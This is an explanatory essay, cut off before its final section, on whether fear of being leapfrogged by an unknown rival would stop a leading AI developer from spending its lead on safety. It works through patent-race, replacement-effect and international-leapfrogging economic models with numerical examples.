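# The fear that a trailing AI developer will leapfrog the leader

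## What leapfrogging means and why it could trouble a leader

In the study of technological competition, leapfrogging means that a follower passes the leader by using a different or cheaper method, instead of catching up along the same path. Economists were modelling it in patent races by the early 1980s. In artificial intelligence (AI), the fear of being leapfrogged gives even a developer far ahead of its rivals a reason not to slow down and use the time to make its systems safe.

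A frontier AI developer builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. During training, computers adjust billions of numerical settings to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, which exceeds 10²⁵ for a frontier model.

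A paradigm is a basic way of building AI systems, with its own methods and know-how. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the present one, deep learning, as a way of turning ever-larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance, and says it has been dominant for at least a decade. Some researchers doubt that language models, its best-known product, can lead to the most advanced AI. According to Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* (2026), Fei-Fei Li thinks these models don't understand the physical world and favours "large world models" that can reason about it and interact with it.

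A rival could surprise a leader without going that far, by finding an efficiency breakthrough, a method that reaches the same capability with much less computing. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing and an efficiency of 1, while a challenger has 10 units and a method 20 times as efficient. The challenger's effective compute is 200, against the leader's 100. If the leader then adopts the same method, its effective compute rises to 2,000.

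### Catching up, leapfrogging and the length of a lead

Two neighbours are shovelling snow from identical driveways, and one is half done before the other starts. The late starter would catch up by shovelling faster and drawing level, but would leapfrog by fetching a snow blower and finishing first. The early starter could judge from the other's shovelling pace how long a coffee break they could safely take, but that estimate, though correct for shovelling, would be useless once the other switched to a snow blower.

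In AI, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. If one developer's model reaches a certain test score in January and a competitor's model first reaches it in September, the lead in January was eight months. Nobody could have known that figure in January, because estimating a present lead means forecasting how fast a competitor will move. Forecasters base their estimates on what they can see of the competitor's earlier models, chips and spending. Present capabilities are also uncertain, since a developer may have a better system than any it has released. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate.

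In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how far the nearest laggard trailed the leader in six strategic technologies of the Cold War. The gaps ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the fission bomb was 49 months.

### The argument in steps

The fear of being leapfrogged becomes an argument about safety in four steps:

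1. A developer far ahead of its rivals could slow down and spend part of its lead on safety.
2. It can measure that lead only against known rivals on the same path.
3. A rival on another path, perhaps one nobody has heard of, may be closer to overtaking than the measurement suggests.
4. So the developer does not trust its lead, and keeps racing.

No developer has a wide lead today. First place on a widely cited index changed hands again in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The argument therefore concerns a possible future leader.

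The least disputed part of the argument is that a long lead makes room for safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of an AI system is finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. A frontrunner with a sizeable lead has time for it, and can even accept safeguards that make its system slower. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield likewise argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the larger the gap to second place, the less reason the frontrunner has to trade safety for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the race, writes in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that every month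 of lead will matter for safety.

All of this concerns the lead a developer really has. What it does depends on the lead it believes it has, and a recent economic model helps to show how much that can change. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Write *t* for the leader's level of technology, *s* for the rival's, π(*t*, *s*) for the leader's flow of profit, and λ(*t*) for the rate at which disaster strikes while the leader advances through level *t*. With the rival standing still, the leader goes on as long as

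∂ log π(*t*, *s*) / ∂*t* > λ(*t*),

that is, as long as the proportional gain in profit from a small advance exceeds the risk of losing everything. In the model, a rival at a higher level never lowers the left-hand side and may raise it.

In a simple case, the firms divide a fixed prize, and each firm's share is proportional to e raised to the power of its technology level. The proportional gain from a small advance then equals the rival's share of the prize. A leader that holds 95 per cent of the prize and faces a disaster rate of 0.1 will stop, because 0.05 is less than 0.1. If the same leader believes that an unseen rival is level with it, the gain rises to about 0.5 and the leader goes on, even though its visible competitor has not changed. The unseen rival is an addition to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, leaving no room for a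 leapfrog.

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support halting development if all his competitors were certain to halt too. He said he thought he would. A halt on those terms could only cover known competitors, so a newcomer nobody has heard of could undermine it.

The usual worry about AI races is that they put pressure on whoever is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played an imaginary AI race, and those who trailed were more likely to choose unsafe development. According to the leapfrogging argument, the leader is under pressure too, because it cannot be sure it is ahead if it cannot rule out a hidden rival.

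In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. One assumption is that another actor is already racing or is likely to. Without it, they observe, there is no urgent need to race. A leader can investigate a known rival's intentions, but no investigation can rule out an unknown rival with an unknown method. A leader that accepts this possibility as sufficient reason to race will never consider its lead long enough to slow down.

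### Bostrom's early version

Most parts of this argument appear in *Superintelligence* (2014), spread over several chapters. Bostrom writes that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, even if the other project does not exist. His example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably not have built so quickly had they not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. He says the severity of a race depends partly on whether the competing teams are pursuing different approaches and on what they believe about one another.

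Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom explains why a newcomer might arrive without warning. The search for AI could look hopeless until an unexpected breakthrough shows that the goal was a few steps away, and the last critical idea might come from an individual or a small group. In 2017 he judged that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through a critical algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

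The book also explains why a long lead might be secure. Followers benefit from a leader's ideas much as a cyclist benefits from the slipstream of the rider in front, but a follower that drops too far back can no longer use what the leader is discovering. That is reassuring about followers on the same path, but a challenger with its own method does not depend on the leader's discoveries.

The model Bostrom uses to illustrate the race dynamic is a reason not to read too much into his version. In this simple model, each team's performance depends on its capability, less a penalty for the safety precautions it takes. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take fewer risks, on average, than teams that know everything, because teams cut corners when they know the contest is close. Ignorance of one's rivals is therefore not enough to produce a race, and a leader must also assume something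 alarming about what it doesn't know.

The other difficulty came up soon after publication. In *Superintelligence 28*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve at the critical stage. Some of them make less sense if building it is "a long and incremental slog". Leapfrogging is also less plausible in that case, because a single clever idea would produce a smaller advance.

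### Four conditions for a warranted fear

A leader's fear of being leapfrogged is warranted only if four conditions all hold: (1) the trailing developer's new method is much better than the leader's; (2) the leader does not already have it; (3) the leader does not notice it in time; and (4) the leader cannot copy it before being overtaken matters.

A challenger's method must be good enough to make up for the leader's greater resources. A challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a tenfold gain in efficiency just to match the leader's effective compute, and it will usually have less money and fewer staff. Many methods look good in a small demonstration, but the gain must also last in a full-size system.

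It can be hard to tell from outside whether the leader already has a method. Bostrom's book gives an example from cryptography. In 1976 and 1978, academic researchers published two of the central ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. It later came out that cryptographers working for the British government had known both ideas since the early 1970s. An outsider's apparent breakthrough may likewise be something the leader has quietly used for years. A leader may also have the better method but not use it, because its staff and equipment suit the old one. Since a method protects a leader only when it is in use, this leader is as exposed as one that never had the idea, and the two cases can be treated alike for most purposes.

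A leader may see a challenger coming in time, because ideas spread between companies. Bostrom noted in 2017 that the large AI companies regularly presented their work at conferences and that researchers and interns carried ideas with them when they changed employers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a challenger that is dangerous because its method needs little computing leaves little for anyone to notice.

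Copying is a matter of dates. Let *n* be the month in which the leader learns of the method, *c* the number of months it needs to copy it, and *m* the month in which being overtaken begins to do lasting harm. The leader is safe if

*n* + *c* < *m*.

A leader that learns of a method in month 3 and needs six months to copy it regains the lead by month 9. If the harm begins in month 12, the leader has lost only some pride and perhaps some customers. If copying takes a year, the leader doesn't finish until month 15, after the harm has begun. Bostrom thought in 2014 that switching to a rival's superior approach might take many months even for a project able to watch that rival closely, so *c* is not negligible. A leader that learns of the method only when the finished system appears also has a large *n*.

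People disagree most about the value of *m*, because it depends on what kind of race this is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear that the first actor to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. If that is right, and if AI systems also speed up the research that improves them, a challenger might need to be ahead only briefly. Askell and colleagues consider the case for such a finish line speculative and suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead without a final winner. In that kind of race, a well-funded leader can often recover from being passed.

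All four conditions must hold for the fear to come true. If each had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities, and the conditions are not independent. A method that breaks completely with current practice is probably both harder to notice and slower to copy than a refinement. A one-in-sixteen chance would also matter a great deal if the loss were permanent, but very little if it meant a bad year for sales.

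## The 1983 patent-race model: when a leader can slow down

How hard a leader needs to work depends on what its rivals could still do. Economists first studied this in patent races, where several firms research the same invention and the first to finish takes most or all of the reward. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a trailing firm's ability to retake the lead determines whether such a race stays competitive or shrinks to a single firm.

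Leapfrogging has a wider meaning in their paper than it usually has in debates about AI. A follower leapfrogs whenever it passes the leader in accumulated knowledge, even if both firms work in the same way. If no follower can do this, the leader may preempt its rivals, meaning that they give up because they see they cannot get ahead. In all three of the paper's models, firms ignore empty threats. A firm can't scare off a rival by vowing to stay in the race whatever happens if both know that it would later be better off leaving.

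### A head start that nobody can overcome

In the simplest model, two firms spend money on research at the same fixed rate. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research. The firm that started first therefore always has the better chance, though the other could still win by luck. One firm on its own could expect to make a profit, but if both stayed in the race until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

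The late starter then does no research at all, however small the other firm's head start. At first, a firm's chance of success is too low to cover its costs, and it continues only because its chances will improve. Eventually it has enough experience to break even from then on, even if its rival never leaves. The early starter reaches this point first, and because nothing will make it leave after that, the late starter has to. Both firms can work this out on the first day, so the early starter has no reason to give way and the late starter would only be spending money on a race it will have to abandon.

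The late starter may drop out of the race even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite.

### A breakthrough that puts the follower in front

Fudenberg and colleagues next divide the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start developing a patentable design, and everyone learns immediately when a firm has done so. A follower with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader.

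Some invented numbers show why the leader might then quit. Suppose the patent is worth 20 and that firms discount future money at 5 per cent a year. A firm in the second stage pays 1 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once in five years on average. By the paper's formulas, having the second stage to oneself is worth

(0.2 × 20 − 1) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 12,

while sharing it with a rival is worth

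(0.2 × 20 − 1) / (0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 6.7.

The leader, still in the first stage, pays 0.8 a year for research and completes that stage at a rate of 0.1 a year, which won't improve. While the second stage is empty, reaching it is worth 12, so the leader's research brings an expected 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 a year, more than it costs. Once the follower is in the second stage, the leader can at best join it there, which is worth only 6.7. The leader's research then brings an expected 0.1 × 6.7 = 0.67 a year, less than it costs, so the leader drops out and the former follower continues alone.

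If a firm's chances in the first stage improve with experience, a leader that has been working long enough will stay in the race even after a rival passes it, because it expects to complete the stage soon. A follower may therefore win a monopoly if it breaks through early, but if it breaks through later, the leader will keep competing. Depending on the costs and probabilities, a follower may quit at the start, try for a limited time, or carry on unless the leader completes the first stage soon enough.

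A challenger with a new AI paradigm would resemble the lucky follower, except that the leader in this model learns of the breakthrough immediately.

### Progress that the leader sees too late

In the last of the three models there is no luck in the research. A firm makes the discovery when it has completed a fixed number of steps. In each period it chooses one of three effort levels:

- effort 0 gains no steps and costs nothing;
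- effort 1 gains one step at a low cost, *c*₁;
- effort 2 gains two steps at a high cost, *c*₂, which is more than twice *c*₁.

Hurrying therefore costs more per step, and a firm without rivals would always choose effort 1. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has done more work wins. If they have done the same amount, each has an even chance of winning.

Each firm knows what its rival did in all previous periods, but not what its rival is doing in the current one. This information lag lets a follower gain ground before the leader can respond.

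According to Proposition 3 of the paper, two firms that are level both choose effort 2, provided the finish isn't too far away. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at effort 1. If the gap is one step and the finish is again not too far away, each firm chooses randomly between two actions, with fixed odds.

Suppose the prize *V* is 20, low effort costs 1, high effort costs 3, and the leader has three steps left.

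| Follower's position | Leader's choice | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Effort 2 | Effort 2 |
| One step behind | Effort 1 with probability 3/7, effort 2 with probability 4/7 | Quits with probability 8/9, effort 2 with probability 1/9 |
| Two or more steps behind | Effort 1 | Quits |

Racing is expensive when the firms are level. If both have six steps left, each pays 3 per period for three periods, a total of 9, for an even chance of winning 20. Together they spend 18, whereas a firm with no rival would take six periods and spend 6.

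With a gap of one step, each firm has to be unpredictable. If the follower knew the leader would go slowly, it would sprint and draw level, but if it knew the leader would sprint, it would quit, and the leader would be paying for speed it didn't need. The odds in the table leave each firm indifferent between its two options.

The follower has four steps left. If it sprints while the leader goes slowly, the firms are level with two steps to go. That position is worth 20/2 − 3 = 7, half the prize less the cost of one more sprint. Reaching it costs 3. If the leader goes slowly with probability *p*, the follower is indifferent between sprinting and quitting when

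7*p* − 3 = 0,

which gives *p* = 3/7.

Sprinting leaves the leader 1 worse off than going slowly if the follower has quit, but 8 better off if the follower is sprinting too. The leader is therefore indifferent between sprinting and going slowly when the follower quits with probability 8/9 and sprints with probability 1/9. The follower draws level only if it sprints while the leader goes slowly, which the leader does with probability 3/7. The chance of both is 1/9 × 3/7 = 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

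Now suppose the follower is two steps behind, with five left. Even if it pays 3 to sprint while the leader goes slowly, it will still be one step behind, a position worth nothing on average. So it drops out, and the leader never needs to sprint.

Doubling the prize to 40 changes the leader's behavior only when it is one step ahead, where its probability of going slowly falls from 3/7 to 3/17. A leader two steps ahead still always goes slowly, since in the paper's words a higher prize has "no impact" at that distance. By the paper's formula, the follower's chance of quitting rises from 8/9 to 18/19, because a leader with more to lose will sprint even when the risk of being caught is smaller. Fudenberg and colleagues say that a higher prize makes the follower try harder too, but that doesn't hold in this example.

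They also consider halving the information lag, so that each firm can do half as much in a period. A follower then keeps trying only if it is no more than half a step behind. As the lag shrinks towards zero, so does the lead needed to make a rival give up, and the result approaches that of the simplest model, in which any head start is enough to do so.

### How large a lead is large enough

A leader with a wide margin relaxes, then, unless a rival can gain more than the whole lead unseen or in one jump. Fudenberg and colleagues don't work out what happens when the lag is longer, but extending their reasoning suggests a rough rule. A leader can go slowly if

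lead > (rival's top speed − leader's relaxed speed) × information lag.

In the 1983 model, the right-hand side is (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 step, so a lead of one step is too small, but two is enough. Suppose instead that a leader learns of its rivals' work six months late, and that a rival with a new method could move at four times the leader's relaxed pace. In those six months, the rival would make as much progress as the relaxed leader makes in 24, so it would gain 18 months' worth of progress on the leader. A leader with only 12 months' worth of progress in hand could fall behind before it knew it was in a race, while one with 24 would have time to respond. A sudden breakthrough would increase the lead required.

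To use such a rule, a leader must know the rival's top speed. Both firms in the 1983 model know that neither can gain more than two steps in a period, because they have the same abilities. A leader worried about an unknown method has no such figure. Fudenberg and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that once firms differ in efficiency, it is no longer reasonable to assume that each knows what the others stand to gain.

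In the model, a comfortable leader slows down but doesn't stop, because a follower two steps behind would catch up if it sprinted for a period while the leader did nothing. The leader slows down only to save money. It could spend the savings on making its product safer, but the model gives it no reason to.

Later models cast doubt on whether the leader can relax. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey by a co-author of the 1983 paper, compares the secure leader to a boat in a sailing race. The boat doesn't need more sail, because it can stay ahead by blocking the wind for the boats behind. This works when the leader can guarantee success. If research is uncertain, a follower may catch up or leapfrog, and preemption becomes less likely. In several models with successive stages, a firm that completes a stage has reason to increase its spending, or at least not to cut it, even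 when it is ahead and likely to win.

Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, published in 2003, in which the leader slows down even though it could still lose. A firm's chance of success in these simulations depends on both its past and its present research. The leader can therefore spend less and rely on the knowledge it already has, while the follower spends more and closes the gap. So a leader that slows down may be safe, as in the 1983 model, or may find it cheaper to accept some risk of losing.

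Secrecy has mixed effects too. In the 1983 model, an information lag keeps a close follower in the race and keeps the leader alert. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a different decision: when to stop improving an invention and patent it. Two firms improve their inventions in private, and the first to patent does better than the second. If they could see each other's progress, each would settle for a weaker invention to patent first, pushing the other to settle for a weaker one still. When progress is private, neither knows whether its rival is about to patent, and both wait longer. Not knowing rivals' progress also reduces the pressure to race in Bostrom's race model.

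But the firms' fear grows as time passes. A rival that has not yet patented has had longer to improve its invention, so each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention of its own. The firms choose when to publish, not how hard to work, so the result applies more to releasing an AI system than to the pace of the research behind it.

### Whether a threat makes the leader work harder

The firms in the 1983 paper can lose only what they spend on research. A real leader usually also earns money from an earlier product, and economists disagree about whether that income makes it work harder or less hard on the next one.

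Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than an outsider, because the new product or process displaces profits the monopolist already earns. This is called the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns 5 a year and would earn 8 with a better production process. It gains only 3 from the invention, while an outsider that could take over the market would gain the full 8.

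The effect is less certain for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones, because a monopolist can sometimes earn more by selling both products side by side. According to Moresi and Schwartz's *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (2023), this can give the monopolist the stronger incentive to innovate when the new product is merely different from the old one, but not when it is of higher quality.

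In Arrow's model, the monopolist keeps its monopoly whether or not it innovates. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked in 1982 what changes if an outsider might get the invention first. They treated the contest as an auction in which the firm that spends the most is sure to win the patent. The following example is worked out from formulas for a simple market in Vickers's Oxford thesis on the debate, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985). Suppose the patent covers a technology no better than the incumbent's own, so it is valuable to an outsider only as a way into the market. A monopolist earns 9, and two competitors earn 4 each. The outsider would pay up to 4 for the patent, and the incumbent would pay up to 9 − 4 = 5 to keep the outsider out. So the incumbent innovates first and remains a monopolist, and it may never use the invention.

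This argument depends heavily on there being one incumbent and one way to enter the market. If two firms already share the market, a third would reduce each one's profit from 4 to 2.25. Each incumbent would pay at most 1.75 to keep it out, less than the 2.25 the newcomer would pay to enter. Keeping the newcomer out benefits both incumbents, but neither wants to pay for the other's benefit. Several firms near the front of AI development would have the same problem.

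Preemption is also difficult when there are several possible new methods, because the incumbent must secure all of them and the challenger needs only one. If two patents would each let the challenger in, the incumbent has to outbid it on both. That costs 4 × 2 = 8, which is more than the 5 in profits it would protect. Preemption can still be worthwhile if entry would set off a price war that left almost no profit for anyone. But as Vickers points out, new opportunities keep appearing, so the incumbent has to keep preempting.

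Another objection is that the two firms could sell patents to each other. Salant (1982) argues in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the firm that is better at research would then always win the race, so an inefficient incumbent would never preempt an efficient entrant. Vickers doubts that this matters much in practice, because competition authorities would probably block a sale that preserved a monopoly.

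### Reinganum's uncertain race

In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum challenged the treatment of a patent race as an auction, because spending more on research improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee success. In her model, each firm chooses how intensively to do research, discovery comes at random, and the winner of a sufficiently radical innovation takes the whole market. Under these conditions, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Reinganum (1984) sums up the result in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, writing that the incumbent will patent the innovation "less often than not".

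Vickers gives a compact version. Let *x* be a firm's own rate of success, *y* its rival's rate, *V* the prize, *c*(*x*) the yearly cost of research, *r* the discount rate and π the incumbent's present yearly profit. The incumbent chooses *x* to maximise

[π + *xV* − *c*(*x*)] / (*x* + *y* + *r*).

The challenger maximises the same expression without π. Each firm increases its research until the cost of a little more equals what it would gain by succeeding, which is the prize minus the value of its present position. The incumbent's position is worth more because the incumbent keeps earning profits until someone makes the discovery. It therefore gains less from success and does less research.

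Gilbert adds that if nobody else is likely to succeed, the incumbent can put off the invention and keep its old profits. A challenger takes that option away, since the old profits may vanish whether or not the incumbent does any research. To see how much difference this makes, let the prize be 100, the discount rate 10 per cent and the yearly cost of research 100*x*². The table gives the rates of success that the firms choose.

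| Incumbent's present yearly profit | Incumbent without a challenger | Incumbent with a challenger | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.327 | 0.354 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

At this discount rate, a prize of 100 is worth as much as 10 a year for ever, so the incumbent in the upper row already earns half of what it could win. The threat of a challenger more than doubles its effort, from a rate that would bring success about once in seven years to a rate of about once in three. It still invests less than the challenger, which wins 52 per cent of the time. Reinganum's result is therefore compatible with a leader that speeds up when threatened.

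Gilbert and Newbery replied that the disagreement came more from the order of moves than from uncertainty. An incumbent that could commit first to a large research budget might still deter the challenger. Reinganum answered that one could just as well assume that the challenger moves first, since the incumbent "may not be aware of its existence" until the challenger invests. Vickers thinks this is a powerful point, though strictly it describes a different game, in which the incumbent lacks information that Gilbert and Newbery assume it has. An AI developer worried about an unknown newcomer likewise has no particular rival to outbid.

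### Why outsiders keep overtaking in growth models

The replacement effect has its most extreme consequences in quality-ladder models, which economists use to explain long-run growth. In these models, each innovation improves on the best existing product, and its inventor earns the profits until someone makes the next improvement. In the standard versions, from around 1990, the leading firm does no research, so an outsider always makes the next advance.

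The reason is that anyone may enter the research contest. Suppose a research project costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next rung, where the winner's position is worth 100. An outsider's expected return is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it just breaks even. If projects were any more profitable, more outsiders would start them until the extra profit disappeared. Now suppose the incumbent's present position is worth 60, after allowing for the risk of losing it. Success would bring the incumbent only 40 more, so it would spend 10 for an expected return of 4. It does better to collect its current profits until someone replaces it.

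Gilbert's survey describes a related model that Reinganum published in 1985, in which each innovation makes the previous one obsolete. The incumbent invests less than any single challenger, but still invests something. In models of this type, research becomes more expensive the faster a firm tries to go, so a small amount of research is cheap enough to be worthwhile even for an incumbent.

In quality-ladder models, an outsider can try to improve on the best existing product without first repeating the work that led to it. Being ahead therefore gives the incumbent no advantage in the next contest. Fudenberg and colleagues assume instead that each firm has to build up its own experience, so a lead persists. AI lies somewhere in between, because a newcomer can read published methods but has no access to a competitor's unpublished methods or computers.

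Patent law can also change the outcome. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, finds that strong protection against later improvements makes followers invest less than leaders throughout a patent's life, because followers must take account of the profits their improvements would displace. In work by Jan Boone that Gilbert describes, fierce competition between products already on sale gives the most efficient firm the greatest reason to acquire a better production process, and that firm tends to stay ahead. When competition is weak, laggards have more reason to catch up or leapfrog.

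### When the prize dwarfs present profits

A developer that believes AGI would be worth many times its current sales has little to lose by displacing those sales. The lower row of the Reinganum table is closest to its position. With present profits of only 0.1 a year, the incumbent and the challenger work at almost exactly the same rate, and the incumbent's share of the wins rises to almost half. The replacement effect, which is the main reason to expect a threatened leader to hold back, has nearly disappeared. The incumbent still works much faster than it would without a challenger, at a rate of 0.359 instead of 0.230.

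In Gilbert and Newbery's argument, the leader has an extra incentive to race if the loser would stay in business, because winning lets the leader avoid sharing a market it could have had to itself. This assumes that there are few other leaders and few other ways to enter the market. If the winner takes everything, the extra incentive disappears, because the leader and challenger are competing for the same prize.

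Neither argument is about a lead in the research itself. In Reinganum's model, past research doesn't affect a firm's present chances, so no firm can be ahead. The 1983 model with an information lag does allow a lead, and a leader far enough ahead goes slowly whether the prize is 20 or 40. A leader can therefore slow down even when the prize is very large, if it is confident that no rival can catch up unnoticed. Without that confidence, the profits it already earns will do almost nothing to slow it down.

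## Why leaders stay with old methods: national economies and hard disk drives

In the patent-race models, an incumbent may hold back because a new product would displace profits it already earns. Experience with an old method can also hold it back. Someone who types quickly with two fingers will be slower for the first few weeks of learning to touch-type, and may reasonably decide not to bother. A beginner has no speed to lose, so might as well learn to touch-type from the start.

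Lock-in is a leader's tendency to stay with a method because its skills, equipment or profits depend on it. If lock-in is strong in AI, a leader could know all about a new paradigm and still let a laggard use it to get ahead.

### How the Dutch lost their lead

In 1700, output per person was about 50 per cent higher in the Netherlands than in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was more than 10 per cent ahead. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) suggest in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* that the Dutch were overtaken partly because of their earlier success. Holland already led in shipping, banking and trading, and cotton spinning didn't look attractive by comparison. The somewhat poorer English took it up, and it turned out to have far more potential.

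Brezis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of technological change. Usually, people improve a familiar technology by using it, which economists call learning by doing. Occasionally, a breakthrough forces everyone to start afresh.

The model has two countries, Britain and the United States, with equal numbers of workers. Both can produce food and manufactured goods. A worker produces the same amount of food in either country, but a worker's manufacturing output depends on how much the country has already made with the same technology. British experience helps every British firm but no American firms. Learning slows as a technology matures.

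At the start, Britain makes all the manufactures and America grows all the food. If people everywhere spend a share μ of their income on manufactures, British workers receive that share of world income and American workers receive the rest. So

British wage / American wage = μ / (1 − μ).

British workers earn four times as much as American workers when manufactures account for 80 per cent of spending, and 2.33 times as much when they account for 70 per cent.

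Britain's technological lead keeps growing because only British workers are getting practice. The wage gap stays the same, though, because British progress makes manufactured goods cheaper for buyers in both countries.

Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology. A new technology yields only 4 units a day at first, but will yield 20 once people have learned to use it well. A British firm would get 4 units instead of 10 for the same wage if it switched, so it keeps the old technology. An American firm has no experience with the old technology to give up, and it pays lower wages. The table gives the labour cost of one unit, counting an American day's wage as 1.

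| Share of spending on manufactures | British wage | Britain, old technology | Britain, new technology | America, new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

In the upper row, American firms can undercut British firms with a technology that is less than half as productive. In the lower row they can't quite undercut them, so nobody adopts the new technology and Britain keeps its lead. In general, the follower enters if the old technology's advantage, here 10/4 = 2.5, is smaller than the wage ratio.

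Once American firms enter, the wage ratio drops from 4 to 2.5, and 30 per cent of American workers move into manufacturing. Their productivity climbs with practice, while the British, using a mature technology, hardly improve. When the Americans pass 10 units a day, the countries switch roles, with America making only manufactures and Britain having to grow some food. By the time the Americans reach 20, they earn twice as much as the British. Britain's lower wages then give it a chance to leapfrog when the next breakthrough comes.

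This can happen even if British firms are far-sighted. A firm that knew the new technology would win would still do better to let others go through the unproductive early years, then switch once their experience had made the technology cheaper. Every firm reasons this way, so none starts. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government could make the country better off by paying firms to adopt the technology early.

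In this model, the lead changes only when a breakthrough arrives from outside. Furukawa (2014), in *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition*, shows that the lead can also pass back and forth without an outside breakthrough if innovation is profitable enough for both countries and each learns well from the other. A follower that only absorbs the leader's knowledge can at most catch up, so it must also innovate to get ahead.

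### Would an AI developer make the same mistake?

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging:

1. Wages must be much lower in the challenging country than in the leading one.
2. The new technology must look unproductive at first to experienced producers.
3. Experience with the old technology must not be too useful with the new one.
4. The new technology must eventually be much more productive than the old one.

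Low wages matter in the model because they let a follower make money with a method that doesn't yet work very well. Competing AI developers have no wage gap on that scale, since they mostly hire from the same pool of researchers and need similar chips. The closest equivalent is the revenue a developer gives up when it uses its people and chips on an unproven method. A leader that moves its best engineers to such a method takes them away from products with paying customers. A newcomer has no such products, and its investors may fund years of research without sales, which gives it some of the advantage that low wages gave the Americans.

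An efficiency breakthrough is attractive from the first day, and a leader with the most computers has the most to gain from it, so this kind of lock-in is no reason to expect a leader to ignore a cheaper way of doing what it already does. A new paradigm is more dangerous to the leader because its early systems may do worse than mature language models at everything customers currently pay for.

AI is least likely to meet the condition that experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. In the example, learning raises the new technology's output by 16 units a day, from 4 to 20. If experience with the old technology were worth more than 6 of those units, British firms would start above 10 units a day and would switch immediately. So the leader would switch even if only a little over a third of what it knows carried over.

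An AI developer that changed paradigms could probably still use much of what it had. Its data centres would keep their value if the new method ran on the same chips, and its engineers would still know how to run one training job across thousands of machines. A huge collection of text, though, might be of limited use to a system that learned mainly from video or from controlling robots. Researchers' instincts about which experiments to try might carry over least well, and could even mislead them. A paradigm that needed both different chips and different data would come closest to the fresh start in the model.

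As for the last condition, nobody can know in advance how good a new paradigm will become. The model also applies only if the old technology has nearly stopped improving. If British productivity had kept rising as fast as American productivity, the Americans would never have caught up.

Another difference may matter more than any of the four conditions. British firms refuse the new technology because whatever they learn from it will benefit their competitors just as much. An AI developer keeps much of what it learns, so its position is closer to that of the British government. Suppose its output with the new method would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 in successive years, against a steady 10 with the old one. If it switched, it would produce 6 less in the first year and 2 less in the second, but it would make up the loss by the end of the fourth year and be 10 ahead by the end of the fifth. It could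 also reduce the initial loss by having a small team develop the new method while the rest of its staff kept using the old one.

A leader could stay ahead through two poor years with a three-year lead, but probably not with a three-month lead. Racing may therefore make lock-in worse by leaving the leader no time to explore a method that is slow to produce results.

Some of what an AI developer learns leaks to competitors, which gives a leader some reason to behave like a British firm, wait for newcomers to find out which new paradigm works, and then copy it. Waiting is safe only if the leader can copy quickly enough. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical study in which firms keep what they learn to themselves, describes another risk, which is that a challenger can delay an established firm's switch to the new technology, or deter it altogether, by choosing when to enter.

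### Smaller drives for smaller computers

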